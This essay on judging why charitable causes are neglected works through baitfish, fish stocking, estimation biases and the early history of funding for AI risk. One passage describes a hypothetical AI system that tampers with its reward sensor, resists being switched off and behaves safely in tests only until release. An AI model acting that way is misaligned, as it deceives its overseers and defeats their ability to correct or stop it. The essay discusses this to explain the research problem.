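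## How can one find out why a problem is neglected?

The scientists who gave up on eradicating yellow fever had a reason that anyone can look up, which is that monkeys carry the virus. Funders who pass over a cause seldom publish their reasons, so a donor who wants to know them usually has to ask. The enquiry can follow the premises of the argument from neglect:

1. List the people and organisations that could have worked on the problem.
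2. Find out which of them looked at it.
3. Ask those who looked why they stayed away or gave up.
4. Decide whether each reason concerns the promise of the cause, the funder's values, the funder's incentives or plain ignorance.
5. Lower the estimate of the cause only for reasons that concern its promise, and consider differences in values separately.

Listing the people who work on a problem takes research. In GiveWell's post on broad market efficiency, Karnofsky concluded that donors can't tell whether a cause lacks money from how dull or far-fetched it sounds, and that they have to find out who is working on it. The list should include people who tried and stopped, since they often know the most about the obstacles.

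The answers need interpreting, because a foundation officer may say a proposal "doesn't fit our strategy" whatever the real reason. It helps to ask whether the foundation would have paid if it had been sure of success. If not, its refusal is hardly evidence about the cause, because it would have refused an excellent project too. Suppose five funders didn't pay for the parasite drug. One works only in its home city, one needs results within two years, two had never heard of the disease, and the fifth had seen patients stop taking the drug because of nausea. Only the fifth funder's refusal gives the donor a reason to think less of the drug.

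The donor should then look into the nausea itself. If patients do stop taking the drug because of it, the donor should lower the estimate, but not lower it again for the refusal, which was based on the same fact. If chemists have since fixed the problem, the donor can raise the estimate again.

A problem can also be neglected for a mix of reasons. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, a statistician describes a paper they co-authored that other researchers have cited only three times in 20 years. The statistician suspects that its dull title put readers off, but also thinks that a similar paper from a year earlier was better.

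### Choosing by the reason for neglect

A cause that funders ignore for reasons unrelated to its impact is a better pick than one that is merely neglected. In the earlier example, all the causes looked equally promising (P = 10), but the hidden part u averaged −4 in the small causes, which had $1 million each, so the next dollar there did 6 units of good.

Suppose half of the small causes are small because their patients live in a country that donors rarely think about, and the other half because informed funders turned them down. If u averages 0 in the first half and −8 in the second, its overall average is still −4. But the next dollar does 10 units of good in a cause from the first half and only 2 in one from the second. A donor who chooses among these causes by budget alone does 6 units of good with that dollar on average, while a donor who also knows why each cause is small can choose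 one from the first half and do 10.

It is easy to invent a reason for neglect that makes the cause look good, so the donor should check whether the reason also explains other cases. If nobody funds the parasite drug because funders are indifferent to the country's people, other health problems there should lack money too. If those problems are well funded, funders probably had some other reason for not funding the drug.

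The reason a problem is neglected also affects what kind of work to pay for. If funders don't know about the problem, a good report may be enough to bring in their money. If they know and don't care, a donor may have to pay for the work for as long as it lasts.

### Baitfish

Saulius Šimčikas, an animal welfare researcher, wrote about several problems that almost nobody was working on. In *Fish used as live bait by recreational fishermen* (2018), he estimated that American farms sell between 1 billion and 10 billion baitfish a year. Anglers usually impale these small fish alive on a hook to attract bigger ones. He found no sign of animal activists campaigning against this in the United States.

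Public indifference to fish can't fully explain why animal charities had neglected baitfish, because some of them already worked on farmed fish. It seems more likely that they didn't know about the problem or lacked the time to address it. A grantmaker from Open Philanthropy replied to Šimčikas that baitfish had been on his list to look into for a while. So at least one major funder had not rejected the cause, and a donor who took its silence as rejection would have been wrong.

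Bansal (2022), in *Ban the use of live-bait fish*, looked for everyone who had campaigned on the issue and asked some of them how it had gone. He wrote the report for Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and helps people found them. A campaigner from the Wildlife Conservation Society had won restrictions in parts of northern Ontario but failed in the south and east, where there is a lot of fishing, because the lobby against a ban was strong and governments were unwilling to destroy bait sellers' livelihoods. These reasons concern tractability, so they should lower a donor's estimate for Ontario. But the campaigner was optimistic about other Canadian provinces and the American east coast. In France, an animal charity had persuaded Paris, Grenoble and Saint-Étienne to vote against live-bait fishing.

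Outside France, the successful campaigns had little to do with animal welfare. Governments mostly banned live bait to keep out invasive species and disease, so a campaigner could win a ban from politicians who don't care about fish welfare.

Ten American states and nine Canadian provinces already had bans, and Bansal also recognized that these might be the places where a ban was easy to get. The remaining places would then be harder than past successes suggest, even if nobody there had tried and failed. He thought some easier places probably remained, because so few people had looked.

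Charity Entrepreneurship's *2023 Top Charity Ideas* listed a live-bait ban among five ideas for charities that the organisation hoped to launch early that year. None of the charities it announced as that spring's launches worked on live bait. The founders may have doubted the idea or preferred another, so a donor who notices the gap today should ask them.

### Fish stocking

Fish stocking means raising fish in hatcheries and releasing them into the wild, mostly so that people can catch them. Šimčikas (2019), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that it involves 35–150 billion fish a year, compared with about 75 billion land animals on farms. He found no animal advocacy group working on it and thought the reason might be that advocates didn't know about it.

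If he was right, their neglect was almost no evidence against the cause and no evidence for it. Jacobs (2025), in *Policy advocacy against salmon stocking in Canada does not seem worth it*, spent about 100 hours on the idea of a charity that would campaign against stocking. He put its chance of success at 5 percent, and a civil servant in the relevant ministry told him even this was optimistic. The fishing industry, government officials, First Nations and a large charity that protects wild salmon all want stocking to continue. In the United States, an environmental group won a court case over stocking in 2010, but the agency responsible largely sidestepped the ruling.

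Jacobs was also unsure that a ban would help fish. If fishing boats caught fewer wild fish, people would eat more farmed ones, which probably live worse lives. Only between 0.7 and 20 percent of stocked fish are caught, so a ban might still prevent more suffering than it caused. But he lacked reliable figures for how long the fish stay in hatcheries and how much they suffer there.

Both problems were neglected partly because few people knew about them, yet one led to a recommendation and the other to a rejection. A donor who learns that others didn't know about a problem can disregard their inaction, but then has to do the research that nobody else has done.

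### What the first entrant pays

Šimčikas at first thought it was an advantage that nobody worked on these problems. In *A cause can be too neglected* he argued that it is also a disadvantage, because whoever starts first has to do the groundwork. There is no knowledge to build on, the staff are all beginners, and supporters have to learn about the problem before they will care about it. A donor who wants to support a suicide hotline, by contrast, can fund an existing organisation whose staff already know how to run one.

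Charity Entrepreneurship assumed that a new policy charity in a rich country would cost $100,000 in its first year, $200,000 in its second and $300,000 in each later year. A donor with $600,000 could fund one campaign for three years, or fund the first year of six campaigns and perhaps win nothing. A commenter on Šimčikas's post therefore suggested judging neglectedness by the size of the gift the donor can make, rather than by what one extra dollar would do.

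Until a project has covered its set-up costs, it has increasing returns, meaning that each further dollar achieves more than the last. In a competitive market this seldom lasts. A company whose costs fall as it grows can borrow, expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until growth no longer lowers its costs. A charity can expand like this only if donors notice that it has become more effective and give it more. Some donors to malaria charities might notice, but few donors would know that a small research institute would become much more productive if it doubled in size. Increasing returns can therefore last longer in charity, but not forever, because no charity can do more than solve the whole problem.

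Funders may also stay away because their grants would be too small to make a difference, which need not put off a larger donor. If ten small foundations each refuse because $50,000 would achieve nothing, they may all be right, and the cause may still be an excellent use of $1 million.

Some of the work of getting started is easier for people from a related field. Animal charities already know how to lobby legislators and have supporters who care about animals. But their usual campaigns against companies would be less useful against baitfish and stocking businesses, because few of these depend on customers who care about animal welfare.

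Šimčikas considered set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, because the first entrant also learns how promising the cause is, and later entrants can use its findings. His own research helped others in this way. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker said it would make his task easier, and Charity Entrepreneurship drew on it for its reports.

### Why the person who sees a gap may overrate it

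Suppose three projects are all worth exactly nothing, and an analyst estimates the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The errors average zero, so the analyst has no bias towards optimism. But the analyst will choose the project with the highest estimate, which will average 0.85. With 100 worthless projects, it would average about 2.5. Smith and Winkler (2006) called the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse.

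Charity Entrepreneurship started its 2022 search with nearly 275 ideas, so its estimates for the winning ideas were probably too high even if the staff made no mistakes in method. The overestimate is smaller when some options really are much better than others. Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007, and this result still held.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand, which Smith and Winkler call disciplined skepticism. In the simplest case, where both true values and errors follow a bell curve,

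adjusted estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here m is the average true value of comparable causes, s is the standard deviation of those values, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

Suppose that comparable causes yield 5 healthy years per $1,000 on average, with s = 10. The estimate for malaria is 10, with an error of only 2 after many trials, so its adjusted estimate is 9.8. The estimate for the parasite drug is 50, but if the error is 20, w is 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is 14. The drug then looks about 1.4 times as good as malaria, rather than five times. If the error is 30, the drug's adjusted estimate is 9.5 and malaria becomes the better choice. Estimates for neglected causes tend to have large errors because few people have studied those causes, so they need a larger correction, even if no funder has ever refused the cause.

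The unilateralist's curse, by contrast, arises when many people assess the same cause. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) compares it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. If nine equally well-informed funders independently estimate that the drug yields 5 healthy years per $1,000 and the donor's estimate is 50, the average of the ten estimates is 9.5. If the nine never made an estimate, the donor has no other estimates to average with, which is another reason to find out who has assessed the drug.

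Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity.

A donor who compares a neglected cause with an established one faces another bias, because the first has only a forecast and the second has measured results. People who write forecasts often want the idea to work, and they can't include costs that nobody has foreseen. One could estimate the bias by forecasting the results of established programmes as if nobody had tried them, and comparing those forecasts with the measured results. If the forecasts were four times too high on average, donors could divide the forecasts for new causes by four.

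Bansal estimated that a live-bait ban in Ohio would gain about 440 welfare points per dollar, a measure of how much better off animals would be. The 90 percent interval ran from −95 to 1,035, partly because anglers might replace each fish with many worms or maggots. For fish stocking, Jacobs's central estimate was 18 to 35 suffering-adjusted days averted per dollar, and the standard to beat was 30. His model gave a 1 percent chance of a result below −404 and the same chance of one above 488. With ranges this wide, a high estimate may be mostly error.

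### How far to defer

Both curses give a donor reason to heed other people's judgement, but people in effective altruism disagree about how much. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that on almost every question people should mostly adopt the balance of opinion among those at least as well placed to judge, rather than the view they find most persuasive. When equally informed people disagree, holding a view oneself doesn't make it more likely to be right.

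Yudkowsky attacked such modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, his book on why institutions fail. He thought modesty was popular partly because people are anxious about their status and doubt themselves, though he also held that one should discuss an idea on its merits before speculating about why people believe it. His experiment with light bulbs is a better argument against modesty, since a modest person would probably not have tried it.

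The two positions are not exact opposites. When Lewis's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one commenter warned against assuming that Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version of modesty. Others objected that people must use their own judgement to decide who the experts are. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation* asked what a modest person should do if experts on knowledge reject strong modesty.

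Whether a donor should defer to others about a neglected cause depends largely on whether anyone has an informed opinion about it. Lewis's rule is about what well-placed people believe, and budgets are a poor record of that. A donor who follows it has no reason to defer to the millions of people who have never thought about baitfish. The three experts Bansal consulted were cautiously optimistic, but he discounted this slightly because they had written about the problem or campaigned on it. A follower of Lewis and a follower of Yudkowsky could therefore both support the campaign. They would disagree if several informed funders had rejected it for reasons that both had studied and found weak.

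Deference can also make a group's judgment less accurate. A comment under Lewis's essay describes unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining a personal observation with the average of earlier guesses. The more they defer, the more slowly the average approaches the true weight. If everyone gives 90 percent weight to the earlier average, the typical error of the average after 100 guesses is still about two thirds of one person's error, compared with a tenth if nobody defers.

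People can avoid some of this harm by keeping two estimates, as Lewis proposes in the essay. One is how likely a claim seems to them before they consider other people's views, say 80 percent, and the other is how likely they think it is after adjusting for those views, say 60 percent. A donor could publish the first, so that others learn something new from it, and use the second to decide on gifts.

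### Should unusual values be doubted?

A donor may find that other funders understand a cause but don't care about its beneficiaries. In an exchange with Tomasik, Karnofsky said this gives the donor some reason to doubt their own values. Tomasik at first thought he meant that the donor should care how other people feel, which some donors might not. Karnofsky explained that he was treating other people's values as evidence, and Tomasik agreed to the extent that other people are aiming at the same target.

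If there is a right answer about whose suffering matters and everyone is trying to find it, other people's disagreement with the donor is evidence that the donor is wrong, though weak evidence if most of them have never thought about fish. Their disagreement is no evidence of a mistake if values are like a taste for oysters, which some people have and others lack without anyone being wrong.

Some apparent differences in values are disagreements about facts, such as whether fish can suffer. Bansal's estimate included a factor of 62.5 percent for fish sentience. A donor who took the public's indifference as evidence against fish sentience might lower it to 40 percent, which would cut the estimated benefit to fish by about a third. Lowering the estimated chance of passing a ban as well would count the same disagreement twice, unless the public's indifference also made legislators less likely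 to vote for it.

### When a trial is worth more than further argument

A small trial grant is most useful when a trial can test what the donor is still unsure about, and when the result would determine where much more money goes. Suppose the donor has $1 million, which would yield 10,000 healthy years if spent on malaria. Spending it on the parasite drug would yield 50,000 if the drug is promising and none otherwise. With a 5 percent chance that the drug is promising, the average is 2,500, so without a trial the donor should choose malaria.

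A trial costs $50,000 and leaves $950,000 for whichever cause then looks better. If the trial always gives the right answer, the donor can expect 0.05 × 47,500 + 0.95 × 9,500, or 11,400 healthy years, which is 1,400 more than without it. If it also gives a false positive for 5 percent of unpromising drugs, the donor can expect about 10,950, so the trial is still worth paying for. But if five careful refusals have already lowered the chance that the drug is promising to 2 percent, the donor can expect only about 9,800 with the same trial, compared with 10,000 without it, and should give the whole sum to malaria.

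Charity Entrepreneurship supports trials of this kind. In 2023 it gave $130,000 to HealthLearn, which planned to train at least 1,500 health workers in one African country through an online course and to measure whether their knowledge and practice improved. The results would help HealthLearn's founder decide whether to change the approach or prepare a larger evaluation.

Trials are less useful for campaigns that usually fail. Bansal's figures imply a 10 percent chance of success in Ohio. If a donor thinks it equally likely that such campaigns succeed 10 percent of the time or never, one failure lowers the probability that they ever succeed only from 50 to 47 percent. The donor would learn more by asking a few legislators whether they would sponsor a ban. A campaign in Ohio also can't settle doubts about whether the suffering of fish matters at all.

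## Was neglect good evidence against early work on AI risk?

For more than a decade, AI risk work (research, policy and funding aimed at preventing catastrophe from advanced AI) was about as obscure as campaigning against live bait. But hardly anyone studies baitfish for a living, whereas AI researchers were a profession that could have raised the alarm about the systems they were building. If they weren't worried, an outsider had some reason to think there was little to worry about. Karnofsky found this argument convincing for several years, and later explained in detail why he had given it up.

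### How few people worked on it

Much of the early work took place at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity co-founded by Yudkowsky in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When Karnofsky interviewed its staff in February 2011, they listed four full-time employees, who earned between $36,000 and $80,000 a year. A few other researchers and fellows received board and lodging, and some also got $1,500 a month. The institute spent about $500,000 a year. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

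Karnofsky cited the 2009 figure below in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The 2013 and 2014 figures are from GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), and the last two are estimates by the Center for Effective Altruism (2017).

| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Budget of the Singularity Institute | $541,080 |
| 2013 | Budget of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which also studied other risks | about $1 million |
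| 2014 | Revenue of MIRI | $1.24 million |
| 2015 | All spending on AI safety | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | All spending on AI safety | $6.56 million |

On 80,000 Hours' scale, a field with the institute's 2009 budget would score between 10 and 11 out of 12 for lack of crowding. Peter (2016) recalled in *The AI Safety Landscape* that as late as mid-2014 Yudkowsky was complaining, "somewhat plausibly", that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risks from AI.

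### Asking why others stayed silent

In 2010 one of the institute's donors asked in an online discussion why so few well-known people supported it. The novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson and AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky had all thought about machines more intelligent than people. The donor asked why they weren't using all their influence to warn the world if the danger was as great as Yudkowsky claimed, and suspected that they might know of an objection that the institute's supporters had missed.

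This version of the argument from neglect avoids a common weakness, because these people had certainly met the ideas. It still assumes that anyone who took the danger seriously would have said so, and one reply gave the philosopher David Chalmers as a counterexample. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive by 2100 and that the possible disasters deserved serious attention, but he had not said so in public until the institute invited him to speak at its 2009 conference. He reported that the subject carried a stigma because people associated it with science fiction and with the early failures of AI.

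A later commenter pointed out that work on other extreme risks gets money because of smaller, nearer dangers. Governments pay for defences against ordinary bioterrorism, for example, and some of these would also help against a plague that could kill everyone. AI had no comparable near-term threat to attract funders.

The donor also wrote to experts. The first to reply compared the institute to a cult and said that only a handful of researchers took its central idea seriously. Others in the discussion rightly complained that this was abuse rather than argument. The reply was still slight evidence for the donor's suspicion, because it came from someone who had heard of the idea and dismissed it, though it didn't show how carefully that person had looked into it.

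In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI brought enormous risks as well as benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the staff that his own intuitions about their work mattered little, because he knew so little about AI. He looked instead to people who should know more about it. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed with them, for the same reasons he did. The disagreement is better evidence, because someone who ignores an argument may never have examined it. Karnofsky recognized this problem. He had seen few decisive answers to the institute's arguments, but thought this might be because the people best placed to answer them were paying no attention.

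The staff replied that they did have impressive supporters. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal, found none, and become a donor. At least one person in the profession had also spoken up. In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google and had urged other developers to listen to Yudkowsky.

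Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements such as patents or commercial products. The institute's staff answered that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI might be dangerous. If they were right, outsiders would have seen few achievements even from an excellent institute, but an institute with nothing to publish could have given the same answer. Karnofsky suggested that the institute could prove itself in harmless areas such as speech recognition.

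### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Karnofsky published his full case against donating to the institute in 2012. His three main objections were to its claims, and they would have applied even if hundreds of scientists had endorsed them:

- Suppose that the institute designed an extremely powerful AI with goals it considered friendly to humanity, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people checked the proof. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because nobody could have tested the theory first.
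- Developers could build tools instead of agents. An agent works out the best action and carries it out, whereas a tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it for a person to accept or reject. He thought that tools were much safer and that the institute had almost entirely ignored them.
- The institute expected a sudden jump to general AI. If more limited systems transformed the world first, theories from 2012 would probably be useless. He put the chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant at more than 90 percent.

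In a separate part of the critique, he counted other people's silence among his reasons to doubt the institute. He argued that it should have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued well for claims with such enormous implications. He gave little weight to the support of Thiel and Kurzweil, because both had made public statements that seemed to conflict with the institute's views. He also complained that the institute avoided measurable tests of its abilities, and that in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

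Used in this way, silence is direct evidence about how good the institute was at making its case, and only indirect evidence about AI risk. Karnofsky's advice also separated the institute from the cause. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a fairly promising area for philanthropy, but he rejected the idea that donors who care about a cause should support an organisation because it is the only one working on it. They could put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

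The experts' silence had influenced him more than the layout of the critique suggests. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that the lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise had been his most important evidence about the institute. He had concluded that experts had strong arguments against its work but weren't bothering to state them. Friends in technical fields found the distinction between tools and agents intuitive, so he guessed that this was the experts' argument.

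His reasoning was partly circular. He took the silence as a sign that a good objection existed, and once he had an objection that seemed good, he took the silence as a sign that other people had thought of it too and been persuaded by it. Somebody needed to ask them whether they had.

### Four explanations for the silence

AI researchers could have had several reasons for saying and doing so little about AI risk, and each would lead them to answer differently when asked.

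| Explanation | What it predicts | What a donor should do |
|---|---|---|
| They had examined the risk and rejected it | They give specific objections, and they reject even a careful book on the subject | Lower the estimate of importance |
| They thought it real but too early to work on | They accept that there is a problem but see little value in working on it now | Lower the estimate of tractability, at least for the present |
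| They had not examined it | The arguments are new to them, and they have no settled opinion | Disregard the silence |
| Their field gave no reward for it | They are more worried in private than in public, and start work once money or prestige is available | Disregard the silence |

More than one of these can be true. A young researcher has little reason to study a question if they would gain nothing from it, and a company has little reason to pay for work that would protect the whole world.

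Some early evidence did suggest that experts had considered AI risk and dismissed it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09. According to GiveWell, the panellists were generally sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people. This was an important part of the institute's story. But the panellists agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems to reduce unexpected outcomes, and such research might also reduce the risk from AI.

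### How researchers received *Superintelligence*

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were not interested in the risk, or were afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Early in 2014 GiveWell's staff began investigating and interviewed senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. That June Karnofsky wrote that the staff were trying to learn whether the inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from a failure to act when action might help; he suspected the latter.

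Soon afterwards Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI might surpass people and escape their control. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and thought it made much the same arguments as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or condemn it, which is what we would expect if they had already examined those arguments and rejected them.

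In his account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky described how wrong this prediction was. The book received much favourable attention, and Russell publicly agreed that matching machines' goals to human values is a real problem. Karnofsky read the published criticisms and found none compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools and agents. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

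This is good evidence that many researchers had not examined the risk, because Karnofsky had expected the opposite. It is not conclusive, since he judged the quality of the criticisms himself and heard about most researchers' reactions second-hand. The attention from public figures is weak evidence of what experts thought.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, held a conference on AI risk. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The aim was broad, and Karnofsky did not read the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom. But the letter and what he heard from the conference together convinced him that researchers had no strong hidden counterarguments.

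GiveWell went further and treated the signatures as a reason for concern whatever the signatories had meant. If they supported research on losing control of AI, the danger deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about that danger, the people best placed to examine it were failing to do so. But the same evidence cannot make a danger more likely under every interpretation. If the signatories had never thought about losing control of AI, their earlier silence was no evidence against the danger, so a donor who had lowered their estimate because of that silence should return it to its original level, not raise it further. Useful work might also remain undone, though that doesn't make the danger more probable.

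Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute for research grants tested the fourth explanation. More than 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million, as one would expect if researchers had stayed away because nobody paid for the work. But the call for proposals also covered law, economics and autonomous weapons, and academics often describe work they already want to do in whatever terms a funder likes. The applications are therefore clearer evidence that money could attract people to the field than of how many had been worried about catastrophe.

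### Researchers who had spoken up

*AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, listed prominent researchers who took the risk from superintelligence seriously, in reply to journalists who were still reporting that real AI researchers did not worry about it. He included only senior academics with highly cited work and respected scientists in industry, and only if they had made several strong statements about extreme risk or about a technological "singularity" in the near future. Ten living researchers met these criteria, and he added two pioneers of computing, Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

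Some of these experts had spoken long before the book. Good had described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, said he had taken the idea of superhuman AI seriously since 2006. So a donor in 2010 who thought no expert had ever agreed with the institute would have been wrong.

The list is less useful for judging how common such views were, because Alexander searched for people who held them. It also includes Hans Moravec, who expected intelligent robots to replace humanity and welcomed the prospect. A commenter compared the researchers on the list to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars, arguing that people who are optimistic about such a thing are more likely to go into the field.

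Alexander also looked at the views of the best-known sceptics. Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, thought an AI uprising very unlikely and far off, but still wanted people to consider it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had mixed feelings about the singularity, but thought the stakes high enough to justify some effort even if the probability was low. Alexander concluded that the two camps disagreed mainly about when to start preparing. This fits the explanation that researchers thought it was too early to work on AI risk, although he picked sceptics whose views supported his point.

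Other statements he quotes fit the explanations based on incentives and ignorance. Russell reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately starting to take the issue seriously. One expert reassured readers that intelligent computers would not create their own goals. That misses Bostrom's argument, in which a machine does harm by pursuing a badly specified goal that people gave it.

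### The survey of 2016

The best evidence about the wider field is a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They wrote to 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences, and 352 (22 percent) replied. Alexander summarised the results on Slate Star Codex and disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend. The first two questions in this table concern Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous because its goals don't match human values.

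| Question | Negative answers | Middle answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point to an important problem? | Not real or not important: 30% | Moderately important: 31% | Important or among the most important in the field: 39% |
| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Less or much less: 63% | As valuable: 28% | More or much more: 8% |
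| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | Less or much less: 11% | About the same: 41% | More or much more: 47% |

If researchers had examined the risk and rejected it, most should have said the problem was not real or not important. Only 30 percent did, while 70 percent considered it at least moderately important. Yet 63 percent thought work on it was less valuable than work on other problems. Alexander charitably interpreted this to mean that they accepted the problem was real but saw little point in working on it yet.

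The 63 percent who rated the work less valuable than other problems in AI give some reason to doubt that it was tractable, but only a limited one. Researchers may call a problem valuable because it is scientifically interesting or commercially useful, while a donor who wants to prevent catastrophe has a different standard. Also, 36 percent rated the work at least as valuable as other problems in the field, and it is hard to believe that close to that share of researchers was doing it, given total spending of $6.56 million that year. Even those who considered it less valuable than most problems could have thought it deserved more than the small amount of effort it was getting.

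Alexander also suggested a less charitable interpretation. People often accept an argument without acting on it, because acting would be hard work and make them look strange. He compared the researchers to someone who agrees that poor people's basic needs matter more than luxuries but keeps buying luxuries. This is a version of the incentives explanation, and the survey cannot rule it out.

The answers about timing suggest that many respondents had not thought about the subject for long. Their answers implied a 50 percent chance that by 2062 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2139. If respondents had settled views, the wording should not have changed the date by 77 years.

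The survey has two serious limits as a test of the early silence. First, researchers who cared about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't reply would have rejected Russell's argument, the share who accepted it would fall from 70 percent of respondents to 15 percent of those invited. Second, the respondents answered after two years of publicity about *Superintelligence*, so their views may have been different in 2010. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which Alexander dates to 2012, is closer to that period. The leading AI researchers in that survey put the chance that human-level AI would end in existential catastrophe at 8 percent. They were hardly dismissing the risk with confidence, although the results were not available when Karnofsky wrote his critique.

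### Karnofsky's case for funding

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real, but he wondered whether he had noticed too late. The events that had convinced him might also have convinced other funders, and the cause might no longer be neglected. Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell's work, spent much of the year examining the field. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced in 2016 that Open Philanthropy would make the cause a major priority.

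He attributed the neglect mainly to incentives, because the academic and professional fields of AI and machine learning gave researchers little encouragement to study the risk. The few organisations that did study it had hardly any staff with much experience of mainstream AI research. Musk was the only large private donor he knew of, and was by then focusing on OpenAI, a new non-profit AI company.

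To check this view, Open Philanthropy's staff asked 35 AI researchers for a confidential conversation, and tried especially hard to reach sceptics. They spoke with 25, about three quarters of whom were senior researchers or tenure-track academics. Most of the 25 did not seem to have spent much time on the question. Fewer were strong sceptics than Karnofsky had expected, and those with opinions were generally supportive. However, a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, and people have reason to be agreeable to a foundation that is about to fund their field.

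In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) gave a deeper reason for the silence. He had assumed that such an important subject must have experts somewhere, but he now believed that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise". The risks raised both technical and social questions, were not directly relevant to any recognisable near-term problem, and did not belong to any branch of computer science. In terms of the argument from neglect, he had come to doubt that AI researchers could judge the cause much better than he could.

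This conclusion is plausible but easy to abuse. Karnofsky knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. But the people who have thought most about an unpopular idea are usually those who believe it, and that could be so even if the idea is completely wrong. The conversations with sceptics were a partial safeguard. One of Karnofsky's stated reservations was that his views might come from an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists.

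Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been tractability. Nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, and he had thought methods would change so much before it arrived that earlier technical work would probably be irrelevant. GiveWell had raised a related worry in 2015, that other people would do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand. So Karnofsky had shared the researchers' doubt about starting early, though he considered the cause important and neglected.

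Two things changed his mind. He came to think there was at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He also learned about technical problems that people could already study. One arises when a system learns by maximising a reward signal. A program that plays a video game can raise its reward only by playing better, but a more capable system with access to the outside world might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist attempts to switch it off. It might look safe in every test and do this only after release.

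Even if none of this research proved useful, he thought funding it would help build a community of people who understood the problem, which takes many years. A foundation could therefore supply some of what the field lacked by offering grants and fellowships for work that would otherwise not advance a researcher's career.

The advantage of working in a neglected field could outweigh the disadvantage of starting early. Suppose that work done in 2016 is useful only if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and that the chance of this is 10 percent. The work is then worth a tenth as much as it would be if arrival by then were certain. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in a field with $6.56 million a year as in an otherwise equal field with $656 million, so it would still do ten times as much good after this discount. Karnofsky did not calculate this,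 but argued that the stakes more than made up for such a discount. The comparison assumes that the problem can be solved, which nobody could show.

### How strong was the evidence in 2012?

A donor in 2012 could not know how researchers would react to *Superintelligence* or what they would say in 2016, but we can use invented numbers to estimate how much their silence should have mattered. Suppose the donor gives the case for AI risk work a 10 percent chance of being sound. There are 100 leading researchers, and each has a 5 percent chance of having examined the case. A researcher who has examined it will publicly support it with probability 0.3 if it is sound and 0.02 if it is not.

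If all 100 are silent, the likelihood ratio is (0.985/0.999)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.24, and the chance that the case is sound falls to 2.6 percent. A whole profession's silence can therefore be strong evidence against the case even when very few of its members have looked at the question. But this depends on how freely people speak. If fear of looking foolish makes researchers a tenth as likely to give public support, whether or not the case is sound, the ratio is 0.87 and the chance falls only to 8.8 percent.

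Complete silence is also much stronger evidence against an idea than near silence. If one of the 100 speaks in support, and people speak as freely as in the first calculation, the chance rises to 29 percent. That figure is too high if some researchers are enthusiasts who would support the idea even if it were unsound, as the commenter on Alexander's list suspected.

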